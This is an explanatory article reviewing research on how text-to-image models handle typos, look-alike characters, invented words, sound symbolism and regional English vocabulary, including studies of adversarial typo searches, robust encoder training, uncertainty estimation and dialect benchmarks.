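ByT5, a relative of T5, takes as input the bytes a computer uses to store text, instead of word pieces. Each unaccented English letter is one byte, so "tcennis rpacket" has the same bytes as "tennis racket", in the same order, plus two extra ones. A small typo therefore changes the input only slightly, although the encoder still has to learn that the two sequences mean the same thing.

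Look-alike characters cause problems for both kinds of encoder. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks just like the Latin "a" but has a different character code. Text encoders receive these codes rather than letter shapes, so a substitution that no human reader would notice still changes the input.

Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, tested how much spelling information each kind of encoder retains. They froze the encoder, trained the rest of the language model to spell out words from its output, and then tested it on words that were not in the training set. On the most common 1% of English vocabulary, the model correctly spelled 66% of words with the largest T5 and 98% with the largest ByT5. T5 did a little better on moderately common words, reaching 73%. About 87% of the most common words are single tokens for T5, so the encoder never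 receives their parts separately, whereas less common words usually arrive in several pieces, which give some clue to the spelling.

Liu and colleagues trained text-to-image models that differed only in their encoders and compared them on DrawBench. Raters thought the T5 model matched the prompt better than the ByT5 models, which read characters, on 60% of prompts. The ByT5 models did better on lettering and counting but worse in nearly every other category. They more often left out an object, or drew a banana yellow when the prompt asked for a red one. Adding a small ByT5 to the largest T5 closed the gap to within the margin of error and made the encoder only 4.8% bigger.

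This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of character-level input. ByT5 trained on text in more than 100 languages and processed roughly 70 times less English than T5. Liu and colleagues also used the same guidance weight for every model, and a higher one might have suited ByT5 better.

### Early tests

The misspellings in DrawBench (2022) are severe. "Rbefraigerator" and "Tcennis rpacket" are each a whole prompt, so no other words help to identify the object. Prompts in the rare-word category also lack context, such as "Artophagous" (bread-eating) and "Octothorpe" (the # sign).

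To compare T5 with CLIP on these prompts, Saharia and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter image model with each encoder. They had first tried models of 300 million parameters, but these did badly on DrawBench. Twenty-five people rated each category, and raters preferred the T5 model's match to the prompt in all 11 categories, including misspellings and rare words. T5's training on about 800 gigabytes of web text may explain its advantage on odd spellings. But the ratings only show which model's images people thought were closer to the prompt, so it is possible that neither model drew a recognisable refrigerator.

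A year later, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, included typos in HEIM, a benchmark that covered 12 aspects of image generation, from aesthetics to speed. They added typos to ordinary COCO captions, gave both versions to 26 models (all the recent ones they could access in July 2023), and measured how each model's scores changed, for example its CLIPScore. This test is closer to everyday use than DrawBench, because the other words in a caption can make up for a misspelled one. It also has a paired design, which DrawBench lacks. However, CLIPScore tends to understate the drops that typos cause.

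Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, distinguished three kinds of error. Their examples are all alterations of a prompt about a red ball on green grass under a blue sky:

- **Typing errors** delete, insert, replace, swap or repeat a character, add a space, or change a capital. The ball becomes "rde" and the sky "skky".
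- **Look-alike characters** replace a letter with one of similar shape, as in "rêd" and "0n", where a zero stands for the letter "o".
- **Sound-based errors** keep the pronunciation, as in "a read ball".

Gao and colleagues used a search program to choose the errors. The program removed each word from the prompt in turn to find which one affected the images most. It made five random alterations to that word, kept the one that changed the images most, and went on to the next word until the total change was large enough or it ran out of steps. They ran this search on Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts from each of four collections, which ranged from web captions to prompts typed by users. The table gives averages over the four collections for one version of the search, with CLIPScore multiplied by 100. The unaltered prompts scored 27.3.

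| Kind of error | Characters changed | CLIPScore afterwards | Relative drop | Failures by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 2.6 | 21.8 | 20% | 81% |
| Look-alike | 2.1 | 21.5 | 21% | 82% |
| Sound-based | 5.3 | 21.6 | 21% | 82% |

The final scores are similar partly because the search stopped once it had done enough damage, so the number of changed characters is more informative. Look-alikes needed the fewest changes and sound-based errors needed more than twice as many, though respelling a word without changing its sound often means changing several letters anyway. In a separate trial, Gao and colleagues gradually increased the share of altered words. On one collection of captions, the images again got worse fastest with look-alikes and slowest with sound-based errors.

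The last column is a form of attack success rate. Three people rated how well the images matched the original prompt, and a drop of more than one point counted as a failure. The calculation left out prompts whose rating rose by more than one point, which makes the rate slightly higher. The rate ranged from 70% to 86% across both versions of the search and all four collections.

These figures mean that for most prompts, some error of a few characters made Stable Diffusion fail, not that four out of five typos ruin an image. The model often handled ordinary typos. When Gao and colleagues altered important words by hand, many of the prompts still produced correct images. Even random errors in every word did not lower the score as much as the search did on the same collection of captions. A search for the worst typo will always give a more alarming number than an average over random typos.

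### Small edits in image search

CLIP can also search a collection of pictures, ranking them by how similar their vectors are to the vector of a typed query. This lets researchers test the text encoder without generating any images. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used seven versions of CLIP to search about a million video frames with 190 queries from a long-running evaluation of video search. They then changed the queries' capitalization, spelling or punctuation, cut them down to keywords, or paraphrased them, and compared the rankings before and after.

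The measure of instability is 0 if the two rankings are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, and it gives more weight to the top results. Capitalization had no effect on most of the encoders, because the software first converts the text to a single case. Adding a full stop to the end of a query did change the results, although typos and punctuation generally had less effect than keywords or paraphrases.

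Tran and Rossetto also wanted to know whether the encoders overreact, so they divided instability by the distance that the edit had moved the query's vector:

brittleness = log (instability × average distance between queries / distance moved by the edit)

If adding a full stop moves a query by 2% of the average distance between queries and causes an instability of 0.2, its brittleness is log (0.2 / 0.02), or about 2.3. A paraphrase that moves the query by 40% and causes an instability of 0.8 has a brittleness of log (0.8 / 0.4), or about 0.7. The full stop is rated more brittle even though the paraphrase changes the results four times as much. This is how the study can find that brittleness is greatest for trivial edits even though paraphrases and keywords disrupt the search most.

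Some of that brittleness may come from ranking. Among a million frames, many will have almost equal scores, so a tiny change in the query's vector can reorder them. An image model doesn't rank anything, and a tiny change in its input may change the picture only slightly. The study is good evidence that CLIP's vectors change when they should stay the same, but it can't show how much worse the generated images get.

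Two of the seven encoders were consistently among the most stable. One was a large language model adapted to work with CLIP's image encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had trained the other specifically to resist typos.

### Training an encoder to ignore typos

Their method is called LEAF. It starts with an ordinary CLIP text encoder and trains a copy to give a misspelled caption the same vector that the original encoder gives to the correct one. For each caption, training reduces this quantity:

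loss = ‖original encoder (correct caption) − new encoder (misspelled caption)‖²

To misspell a caption, a program tries a space at 50 random positions, one at a time, and picks the position where it does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Training took 30 passes through 80,000 captions. The new encoder is trained to match the old encoder's vectors, so developers can put it into an existing text-to-image model without retraining the image model.

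The program must not turn one English word into another. Without that rule, it changed a grizzly bear into a "grizzly beer", a stop sign into a "shop sign" and a bunch of bananas into "bandanas". Stable Diffusion drew what these captions described, which was correct because the edits had changed their meaning. In one experiment, CLIP's accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5% with an encoder trained without the rule, but only to 72.6% with one trained with it, presumably because training without the rule teaches the encoder to treat words like "bear" and "beer" as the same. The rule relies on a dictionary, so a few unusual words still got through, including a "smurf board" in place of a surfboard.

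Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the most damaging edits to each COCO caption and compared the resulting images with the original caption. They replaced both of the CLIP text encoders in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The numbers are CLIPScores multiplied by 100.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
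| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

On clean prompts (first row), the LEAF encoders lower the score by 0.50 points (1.6%) for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.10 points (0.3%) for SDXL. When two characters are changed, SDXL's score drops by 23% with the original encoders and 15% with the LEAF encoders, so LEAF removes about a third of the drop.

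The LEAF encoder improves results overall only if people make such errors often enough. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gains 0.43 points on a caption with one bad typo and loses 0.50 on a correct one, so more than half of all prompts would need a bad typo for the average score to rise. For SDXL the share is about 9%. The real thresholds are probably higher, because these are the worst typos a search could find and ordinary ones do less harm. On a second set of captions, from Flickr30k, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still scored higher with its original encoder after one bad typo (30.72 against 30.37), and LEAF scored higher only after a second.

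A low score can mean that the image shows the wrong subject. After two changes to each caption, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its original encoder drew a footballer when the caption described a bear, and a lizard when it described a woman on skis. Typos also triggered the model's filter for sexual content more often. With the original encoder, the filter flagged 0.64% of images from the correct COCO captions and 2.70% after four changes. With LEAF, it flagged 0.46% and 1.44%.

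Tran and Rossetto object that people don't typically type the kinds of symbols and digits LEAF trains on. One of the altered captions begins "8hree teddy bears". Repairing the encoder may not be enough, since Gao and colleagues found that a search could also change the images substantially while keeping CLIP's vector for the prompt relatively close to the original.

All of these drops were measured on Stable Diffusion models with CLIP encoders, which are old by 2026 standards. Newer encoders have not eliminated the problem. In June 2026, Spingarn and colleagues left out DrawBench's misspelled and rare-word prompts because models including FLUX.2 Klein, which uses the language model Qwen3 as its encoder, often failed on them. They give no failure rates, and DrawBench's isolated words are harder than a typo in a full sentence. Many commercial systems rewrite prompts, which probably corrects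 most ordinary typos, so the drops measured on Stable Diffusion are a poor guide to what users of these systems will experience.

### Drawing a misspelling on purpose

In the prompt "a cofee shop with a sign that reads 'COFEE'", the model should ignore the first misspelling, which is probably an accident, and copy the second exactly. Only the quotation marks and the words "that reads" show that the second is an instruction.

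The two tasks place conflicting demands on an encoder. LEAF trains an encoder to give "cofee" and "coffee" the same vector. If it succeeded completely, the vector would no longer indicate which spelling to paint on the sign. A prompt rewriter that corrects spelling could cause the same problem. Lettering requires the encoder to preserve spelling, so reading characters is a clear advantage.

Liu and colleagues showed this with 500 prompts that each asked for a sign with one word on it. They generated four images per prompt with each model and used text-recognition software to read the signs. Character-aware encoders raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The software misread correct signs more often for the ByT5 model than for the T5 model, so the true advantage may be larger.

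The T5 models' mistakes suggest that they partly reconstructed a word's spelling from its meaning. In 11% of images, they added "-ed" to irregular verbs, such as writing "fighted" for "fought". The character-aware models never made this mistake. The largest T5 model never spelled "exquisite" correctly in 100 attempts. These prompts all asked for correct spellings, and a deliberate misspelling should be even harder for a model that works this way, because the word's meaning points towards the standard spelling.

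Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026), in *Imag-Eval*, tested deliberate misspellings as part of a benchmark of 1,140 prompts. Each prompt combines several requirements, such as the number of objects, their colours and the wording of a sign. For the harder cases they wrote second versions with typos and synonyms. They ran six models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, DALL-E 3, Z-Image Turbo and SDXL, and had people transcribe all the text on the signs in the images. The score was the word error rate:

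word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words requested

If a sign should read "COFEE SHOP" and the model writes "COFFEE SHOP", the rate is 1/2, or 0.5. If it writes "COFEE SHOP OPEN DAILY UNTIL LATE", the rate is 4/2, or 2. On prompts that combined all the benchmark's requirements, Gemini had the lowest rate at 0.29, followed by Z-Image Turbo at 0.49. DALL-E 3 scored 4.25 and SDXL 5.55, which means they added a lot of unrequested text.

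The lettering was substantially less accurate with typos than without them at most levels of difficulty. The word error rate can't show why, because it counts a helpful correction and a new mistake alike. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque therefore examined the failures and found that in 30% of cases the model had produced a different misspelling from the one in the prompt.

The altered prompts also contained synonyms, so the typos may not account for the whole difference. Every image used the same seed, and the people who transcribed the signs could see which model had made each one. The error rate also averages over models of very different ability, such as SDXL and Gemini, so it gives little idea of how often a leading commercial system of 2026 would get the "COFEE" sign right.

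## Invented words and nonsense

Unlike a misspelled word, an invented word may have no correct reading, but a text-to-image model will still generate an image from it. A few nonsense strings repeatedly produce the same kind of subject, which led to a claim in 2022 that one model had developed its own words.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often put garbled lettering in its pictures. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that the lettering had meaning. They could only send prompts to the model and look at the results, so they asked for pictures likely to contain writing, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", and entered the gibberish that appeared as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. A string from a picture of two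 whales talking about food produced pictures of seafood.

Daras and Dimakis then tested whether the strings behaved like words. The bird string produced birds in several art styles, although some images showed flying insects instead. Another string from the farmers prompt, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. That is the only success rate in the paper. When they joined the two strings with the word "eating", only some of the images showed birds eating bugs.

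HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reported that Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had no secret language. His best guess was random chance, according to Analytics India Magazine. When he repeated the whale request, he got "Evve waeles", which he took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Adding "3D render" to some of the other strings changed the images. But he also said the bird string returned birds every time, according to IFLScience. An article in The Conversation added that gibberish words don't reliably combine the way words in a real language do. It also noted that removing single characters changed the images in specific ways, which chance alone doesn't explain.

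Daras and Dimakis concede some of this. They write in the paper's limitations section that robust strings are hard to find and took a lot of experimentation. They also suggest a more modest explanation, that CLIP's text encoder happens to give the bird string a vector close to that of "bird". They kept the term "hidden vocabulary" in the title when they presented the work later that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

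The search method makes coincidences likely. If one string in ten happened to suit the caption it came from, a tester who tried 30 strings would find about three apparent translations. Daras and Dimakis don't report how many they tried, so the whale and vegetable examples are weak evidence. The bird string is much stronger evidence, because a critic reproduced it. Overall, the evidence suggests that some meaningless-looking strings reliably produce a particular subject, but not that they form a vocabulary whose words keep their meanings in new sentences.

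### Words made from pieces of other words

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested that the string produces birds because it shares its initial tokens with "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the Latin names of two bird families, the swifts and the weavers. An encoder has to produce useful vectors for words that are split into several tokens, so it learns what each token tends to accompany. A token that occurs mostly in bird names can move the vector towards birds even in a string the encoder has never processed.

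Millière tested the idea by building new words from several languages. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds (*uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *Vögel* and *pájaros*), and DALL-E 2 drew birds. He also tried some of these words on DALL-E mini, a separate model with a different design, training set and tokenizer:

| Invented word | Intended meaning | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
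|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterfly | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | bird | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizard | lizards | houses |

"Voiscellpajaraux" worked in DALL-E 2 even though Millière had cut up the source words without regard to the tokenizer's boundaries, so exact shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. The general look of a word seems to matter too. Millière found more evidence of this with words that had no meaningful parts: "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced an old Italian town. He suggests that the houses from DALL-E mini might be a similar effect, with French-looking strings producing French-looking buildings. Fake Latin species names produced animals or plants, and adding English fragments made the images more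 specific. For example, "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects.

His evidence consists of sample images, without success rates. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured how consistent such pictures are. The study was inspired by "Crungus", a nonsense word that internet users found in 2022 produced a similar creature across seeds and models. Fraser built 200 words from English sound clusters that tend to carry a shared meaning, such as the "cr-" of "crash" and "crush", and from endings such as "-oid". For comparison, Fraser also tested 100 random pronounceable strings, such as "diwoz", and 50 strings of consonants. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 images for each word or string.

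The score for a word is the share of its images whose closest match, among all 5,664 images in the experiment, came from the same word. If the words had no effect on the images, the average would be about 15/5,663, or 0.3%. The actual average was 37% for the sound-cluster words, 21% for the random pronounceable strings and 14% for the consonant strings, although more than half of the consonant strings scored zero. Three of the sound-cluster words scored 100% and, according to Fraser, had no real-world referent. "Snudgeoid" produced robots, "crashax" produced dune buggies, and "broomix" produced an Asterix-style cartoon character.

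Fraser attributes these results to the sounds of the words, but the model receives only their spelling, and ordinary word fragments explain the results at least as well. Fraser disqualified "crashor" and "groomus" for containing "crash" and "groom", but kept "crashax" and "broomix", which contain "crash" and "broom". The sound-cluster words also had five to nine letters, while the random pronounceable strings had at most five, so the sound-cluster words had more room for a recognisable fragment.

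### One similar-sounding word, or a blend of two

People often connect an unfamiliar word with familiar words that sound like it. "Broin" might suggest both "brain" and "bone", for example. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) studied whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, given a nonword like this, would draw one of the two concepts or a blend.

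Their first experiment used 1,000 random pairs of real nouns. They mixed the encoder's output for the two nouns in proportions from 10:90 to 90:10 and generated ten images from each mixture. A noun counted as present if its CLIP similarity to the image passed a threshold, and a pair counted as blended if at least two of the ten images showed both nouns. Equal mixtures produced blends for 62% of pairs, compared with 39% over all proportions. Some blends were scenes, such as a calf in a cave, and others were single objects, such as an armoured spider.

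For the second experiment, Matsuhira and colleagues replaced the usual text encoder with one that takes pronunciations as input and places an invented word near words that sound like it. The image model uses a different kind of vector from the ones this encoder produces, so the researchers compared several ways of converting them. They then ran the same test on 242 invented words, checking each word's images for the two nouns whose vectors were closest to the word's. Depending on the conversion method, 55% to 71% of the words gave blends. The closest noun appeared in at least two of the ten images for 88% to 96% of words, and the second closest for 62% to 87%.

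These figures probably overstate how often blending happens. Matsuhira and colleagues started with 270 invented words and kept those that lay roughly midway between two nouns, where blending is most likely. The 55% came from a conversion method that used the vector of only one real word for each invented word. There was nothing to blend, so the detector must often have found two concepts in a picture of one, perhaps because neighbouring nouns tend to have related meanings. The 71% came from a method that mixed 1,000 words and produced the most abstract images. Matsuhira and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is prone to misread such images.

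The first experiment is more convincing. It shows that the image model can blend two concepts when its input lies between them. But "broin" may not have this effect in an unmodified Stable Diffusion, because the standard encoder receives the word's spelling, not its sound.

### Kiki and bouba

In a classic test of whether sounds carry meaning by themselves, psychologists show people a jagged shape and a rounded one and ask which is "kiki" and which is "bouba". The vast majority call the jagged shape "kiki". The effect also occurs with other invented words, across many languages and writing systems, and in infants. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) describes later experiments that used randomly generated shapes to rule out the researchers' choice of pictures as the cause, and notes that some blind people show the effect when they explore the shapes by touch.

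Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, looked for the same association in Stable Diffusion. They made 324 "sharp" words, such as "kitaki", from letters including *k*, *t*, *p* and *i*, and 324 "round" words, such as "bodubo", from letters including *b*, *m*, *l* and *o*. They put each word into the prompt "a 3D rendering of a … shaped object". They then scored each image by how far its CLIP vector lay towards those of ten adjectives like "spiky" and away from those of ten like "plump".

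For a randomly chosen sharp word and round word, the sharp word's images have the higher spikiness score 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People noticed less of a difference. Participants shown two images and the two words used to generate them matched them correctly 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but only 55% of the time for other pairs. A statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and questions estimated higher success rates, of 89% and 78%.

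Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, copied the human experiments more closely. They tested two versions of CLIP on pairs of shapes that differed only in whether curves or straight lines joined the same points, and counted a pair as correct only when the model matched both shapes correctly. The models matched about 80% of pairs correctly with English adjectives for "sharp" and "curved", but mostly performed at chance with invented words. In another test, which measured which of two shapes affected the model's match score more, the models didn't reliably beat chance even with "kiki" and "bouba".

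Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that the 2023 method picks up regularities in English spelling rather than a link between sound and shape. They cite a 2024 study by Iida and Funakura that applied the method to Japanese models and found no such link, although Japanese speakers show an especially strong one. Japanese has many words for round things that begin with *p*, such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby"), but the 2023 study counts *p* as sharp.

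Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested CLIP on drawn shapes and didn't generate any images, so their study doesn't contradict the finding that Stable Diffusion's pictures tend to look spiky or round depending on the invented word. This tendency could come from thousands of English captions in which words like "prickly" and "plump" accompany matching shapes. It appears when results are averaged over hundreds of invented words, but it is weaker than the human effect and probably has a different cause.

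### What to draw when a word means nothing

Many nonsense strings contain no useful fragment. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) tested version 6.1 of the commercial system Midjourney on 130 prompts that were unlikely to appear in its training captions, including made-up names and scrambled words such as "tractoajrte". Unrelated prompts often returned variants of the same few pictures, which they call default images. One of the ten they identified is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

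Every prompt used the same seed, which makes such repetition more likely. With other seeds, one prompt gave different pictures that shared only some motifs. In longer prompts, the familiar words dominated and the default images disappeared. Simonen and colleagues also analysed 757,728 Midjourney images that people had made with prompts of up to 25 characters. Nearly 5% fell into groups of similar images with dissimilar prompts. This pattern is the opposite of a hidden vocabulary, in which each string would have its own meaning.

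A default image looks finished, so it gives the user no sign that the system failed to interpret a word. In a survey of 48 people, satisfaction averaged 2.4 out of 7 for a default image and 4.6 for an image that matched its prompt. But people don't always notice a failure. When Simonen and colleagues replaced "raven" with "Greagoft" in a longer prompt and showed participants the original wording, satisfaction averaged 4.9, because the picture almost looked as if it could contain a raven. Each condition used a single image, so the exact averages mean little.

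There are several reasonable ways to respond to an invented word:

- **A guess** makes sense when the word offers a clue. A person would also expect "Woldenbüchel" to be a village.
- **An abstract image** avoids inventing a specific object, but it is of little use to someone who had a specific object in mind.
- **Lettering** suits a brand name or a shop sign. Elsewhere it avoids the task.
- **A question** is the only response that can recover a private meaning, but it would annoy a user who made up the word to see what would happen.

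The string alone doesn't show whether the user had something in mind. A sensible default would therefore be to draw a guess and tell the user it is a guess, and to ask a question when the rest of the prompt gives no clue. Simonen and colleagues similarly propose marking the words that had little influence on the picture, or telling users when the system has substituted a nearby concept.

A product with a prompt rewriter is well placed to do this because a language model reads the request first. But the published experiments on invented words cover only older models. The most recent, Fraser's, used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022. Simonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether Midjourney was rewriting their prompts. No comparable test has been published for an image model with a large language model as its encoder, or for a product known to rewrite prompts. These systems might define the invented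 word, replace it or ignore it, but nobody has measured how often each happens.

### Estimating uncertainty about a prompt

To warn a user about a doubtful word, a system must first detect the problem. Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, developed PUNC, a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about a prompt. The image model generates a picture, a vision-language model describes it, and a program compares the description with the original prompt. A poor match indicates high uncertainty.

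The comparison produces two scores. In the simplest case to follow, the program finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, ignoring any words in between:

recall = words in the shared sequence / words in the prompt

precision = words in the shared sequence / words in the description

Suppose the prompt is "a red florp on a table" and the description is "a red ball on a wooden table". The shared sequence is "a red on a table", so recall is 5/6 and precision is 5/7. Low recall means part of the prompt is missing from the picture, which Franchi and colleagues take as a sign that the model doesn't know it. Low precision means the model added details the prompt didn't mention, as it must when a prompt is vague. Another version of PUNC compares the meanings of words using vectors from a language model, so "ball" and "sphere" would count as a close match.

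The test compared normal prompts, which were detailed descriptions of everyday photographs, with several sets of unusual ones. Out-of-domain prompts described satellite and aerial images, microscope images and textures. Vague prompts had the form "An image of [object]". Corrupted prompts were normal prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes, and a harsher version also removed half the words.

The table shows how often each method rated a random unusual prompt as more uncertain than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The PUNC columns are averages over four models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and use recall for the first three rows and precision for the others. The last column gives the best of several methods that compare images, for example by measuring how much two images from the same prompt differ.

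| Unusual prompts | PUNC, shared words | PUNC, similar meanings | Best image comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 91% | 89% | 66% |
| Satellite and aerial images | 89% | 74% | 85% |
| Textures | 57% | 57% | 73% |
| Vague | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | 34% | 74% | 53% |
| Mistakes and missing words | 34% | 74% | 56% |

The perfect score on vague prompts is probably due to their length. If a prompt has five words and the description has 50, precision can't exceed 10%, however good the picture is. The normal prompts were long, so a program could tell the two sets apart without any information about the model's uncertainty. The version that compares meanings did only slightly better than guessing on this set.

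The results for corrupted prompts are also puzzling. Removing half the words hardly changed either PUNC score, though it should have given the model much less information. The word-matching score was 34%, so it usually rated the corrupted prompt as the more certain of the two. The strongest evidence for PUNC comes from the microscope prompts, but it depends on which model writes the descriptions. In the supplement to *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, the meaning-based score on these prompts falls from 89% to 63% when Llama 3.2 replaces Molmo, the vision-language model used for the main results.

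None of the prompt sets consisted of invented words, so PUNC's likely behaviour on them has to be inferred. If the image model draws a ball for "florp", the description won't mention a florp, and the lower recall will correctly raise the uncertainty. If the model writes "FLORP" on a sign, the description may repeat the word, and PUNC would then treat the prompt as understood. Recall also falls when the model leaves out a familiar object, so a system that used PUNC to decide when to ask about a word would sometimes ask about common words such as "chair".

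## Rare and regional words

In Indian English, an eggplant is called a "brinjal". A text-to-image model trained on few captions containing the word may handle it little better than an invented one. But "brinjal" has an established meaning, so a picture of something else is a mistake. Regional words like this are everyday vocabulary for the people who use them, whereas DrawBench's rare words, such as "octothorpe", are obscure almost everywhere.

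### Pairs of prompts that differ in one word

To build DialectGen, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,126 words from dictionaries of regional English. They removed derogatory words and those with no standard American equivalent, then paired each remaining word with its equivalent. GPT-4o wrote prompts containing the American words, and the researchers swapped in the regional ones. "A squid on a counter" became "a sotong on a counter" in Singaporean English, and "brand new sneakers" became "brand new kicks" in African American English. The other dialects are British, Chicano and Indian English.

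Two people checked each pair. Both had to identify themselves as speakers of the dialect and take a quiz that also assigned them to it. A pair passed only if both said that the regional prompt made sense, meant the same as the American one, and had no other reasonable reading in American English. These checks removed 35.9% of the 6,552 prompts, leaving 4,200 (2,100 pairs).

The sentences began as American ones, so they don't show how people in Singapore or Mumbai actually write prompts. But grammar seems to matter much less than vocabulary. In a side experiment with 300 prompts, African American grammar lowered the VQAScores of three image models by only 0.7% to 1.5%, while regional words lowered them by 23% to 31%. (Indifference to grammar is useful here, but it becomes a weakness when word order carries the meaning.)

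### What one word costs

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 image models and five video models. The table gives the relative drop by human rating for some of them.

| Model | Short prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 36.4% | 23.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 29.8% | 16.6% |
| DALL-E 3, without prompt rewriting | 26.6% | 12.2% |
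| gpt-image-1 | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| DALL-E 3, with prompt rewriting | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Wan 2.1 (video) | 48.2% | 32.7% |
| Cosmos-1 (video) | 25.4% | 18.0% |

The study's abstract reports drops of 32.26% to 48.17% for state-of-the-art models. The lower figure is FLUX.1 dev's drop by VQAScore, and the higher is Wan 2.1's by human rating. The range excludes gpt-image-1, which did much better. Released in April 2025, gpt-image-1 is the newest image model in the test, so none of these figures describes the leading systems of late 2026.

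Newer versions of Stable Diffusion were no more robust than older ones. Between version 1.5 and version 3.5 Large, the average VQAScore rose from 47.0 to 51.5 on short Indian English prompts and from 81.3 to 88.7 on the matching American prompts. In both versions, the Indian English score was about 42% lower than the American one.

How far scores drop depends more on the dialect than on the model, and the drop grows with the number of regional words. On short prompts, British words lowered the image models' VQAScores by 4% to 11%, Indian words by 23% to 47%, and Chicano words by 26% to 49%. In a trial of three image models on 100 Indian English prompts, one regional word lowered the score by 33% to 37%, and two or three lowered it by 53% to 58%.

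### Why longer prompts help

A reader who doesn't know the word "sotong" can still guess from the prompt "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral" that it is a sea creature. In the text encoder, "aquarium" and "coral" can likewise influence the vectors for "sotong". The prompt "a sotong on a counter" provides much less context.

The scoring probably accounts for part of the difference too. A picture of an aquarium full of coral matches most of the longer prompt even without a squid, while a picture of an empty counter leaves out the main subject of the shorter one. So the smaller drop on detailed prompts doesn't mean the models interpreted the regional word correctly that much more often. Asking separately whether the picture contains a squid would settle this, but the benchmark scores the whole scene.

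### What prompt rewriting changes

With rewriting, DALL-E 3's drop on short prompts fell from 26.6% to 20.2%. The average conceals opposite effects, which the drops by VQAScore reveal:

| Dialect | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 42.0% | 26.9% |
| Indian | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Singaporean | 25.6% | 12.7% |
| African American | 19.0% | 22.1% |
| British | 3.6% | 6.5% |

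Rewriting helped with the three dialects the model handled worst and slightly hurt results for the other two. The rewriter also lengthens prompts and adds detail, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of translating the word. The comparison is also valid only if rewriting was fully off in the first condition, and users of DALL-E 3 have found it hard to turn off completely.

In a more direct test, GPT-5 translated every prompt into standard American English before Stable Diffusion 1.5 received it. This raised the average VQAScore on regional prompts from 57.8 to 64.6, only about a third of the way to the American prompts' 77.9. The limited improvement is surprising because Zhou and colleagues note that models like GPT-5 can often translate individual dialect sentences accurately.

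Their examples suggest several reasons why rewriting fails. A language model treated "matha", an Indian English word for a monastery, as a typo and changed it to "math". It reworded a sentence about a "dai" (a midwife) but left "dai" unchanged. It turned "two kids opening ang pow" (red packets) into a Chinese New Year scene, and the image model drew lion dances and fireworks. A product also can't reliably detect which prompts need translating, so it has to rewrite them all and risk changing the ones that were fine.

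### When the word has a commoner meaning

"Whip" is slang for a car in African American English, but DALL-E Mini failed to draw the car when given "A man driving his whip". Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to draw the standard meaning of such words even when the rest of the sentence makes it very unlikely. Unlike an unfamiliar word such as "brinjal", which gives the image model little guidance, "whip" steers it strongly towards the wrong object. Language models that rewrite prompts can make the same mistake. In Singaporean English, someone who feels "blur" is confused. One language model rewrote "a guy feeling blur at the front of the class" as a request for "a blurry guy", and the image came out blurred.

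DALL-E 2, an earlier model, often drew both meanings of an ambiguous word at once. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested it on 17 prompts containing words with two senses and generated 12 images from each. About 80% of the images showed both senses. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced the animal and the wooden bat in 11 of 12 images, and "A fan at a hot sports event" produced a supporter and a cooling fan every time.

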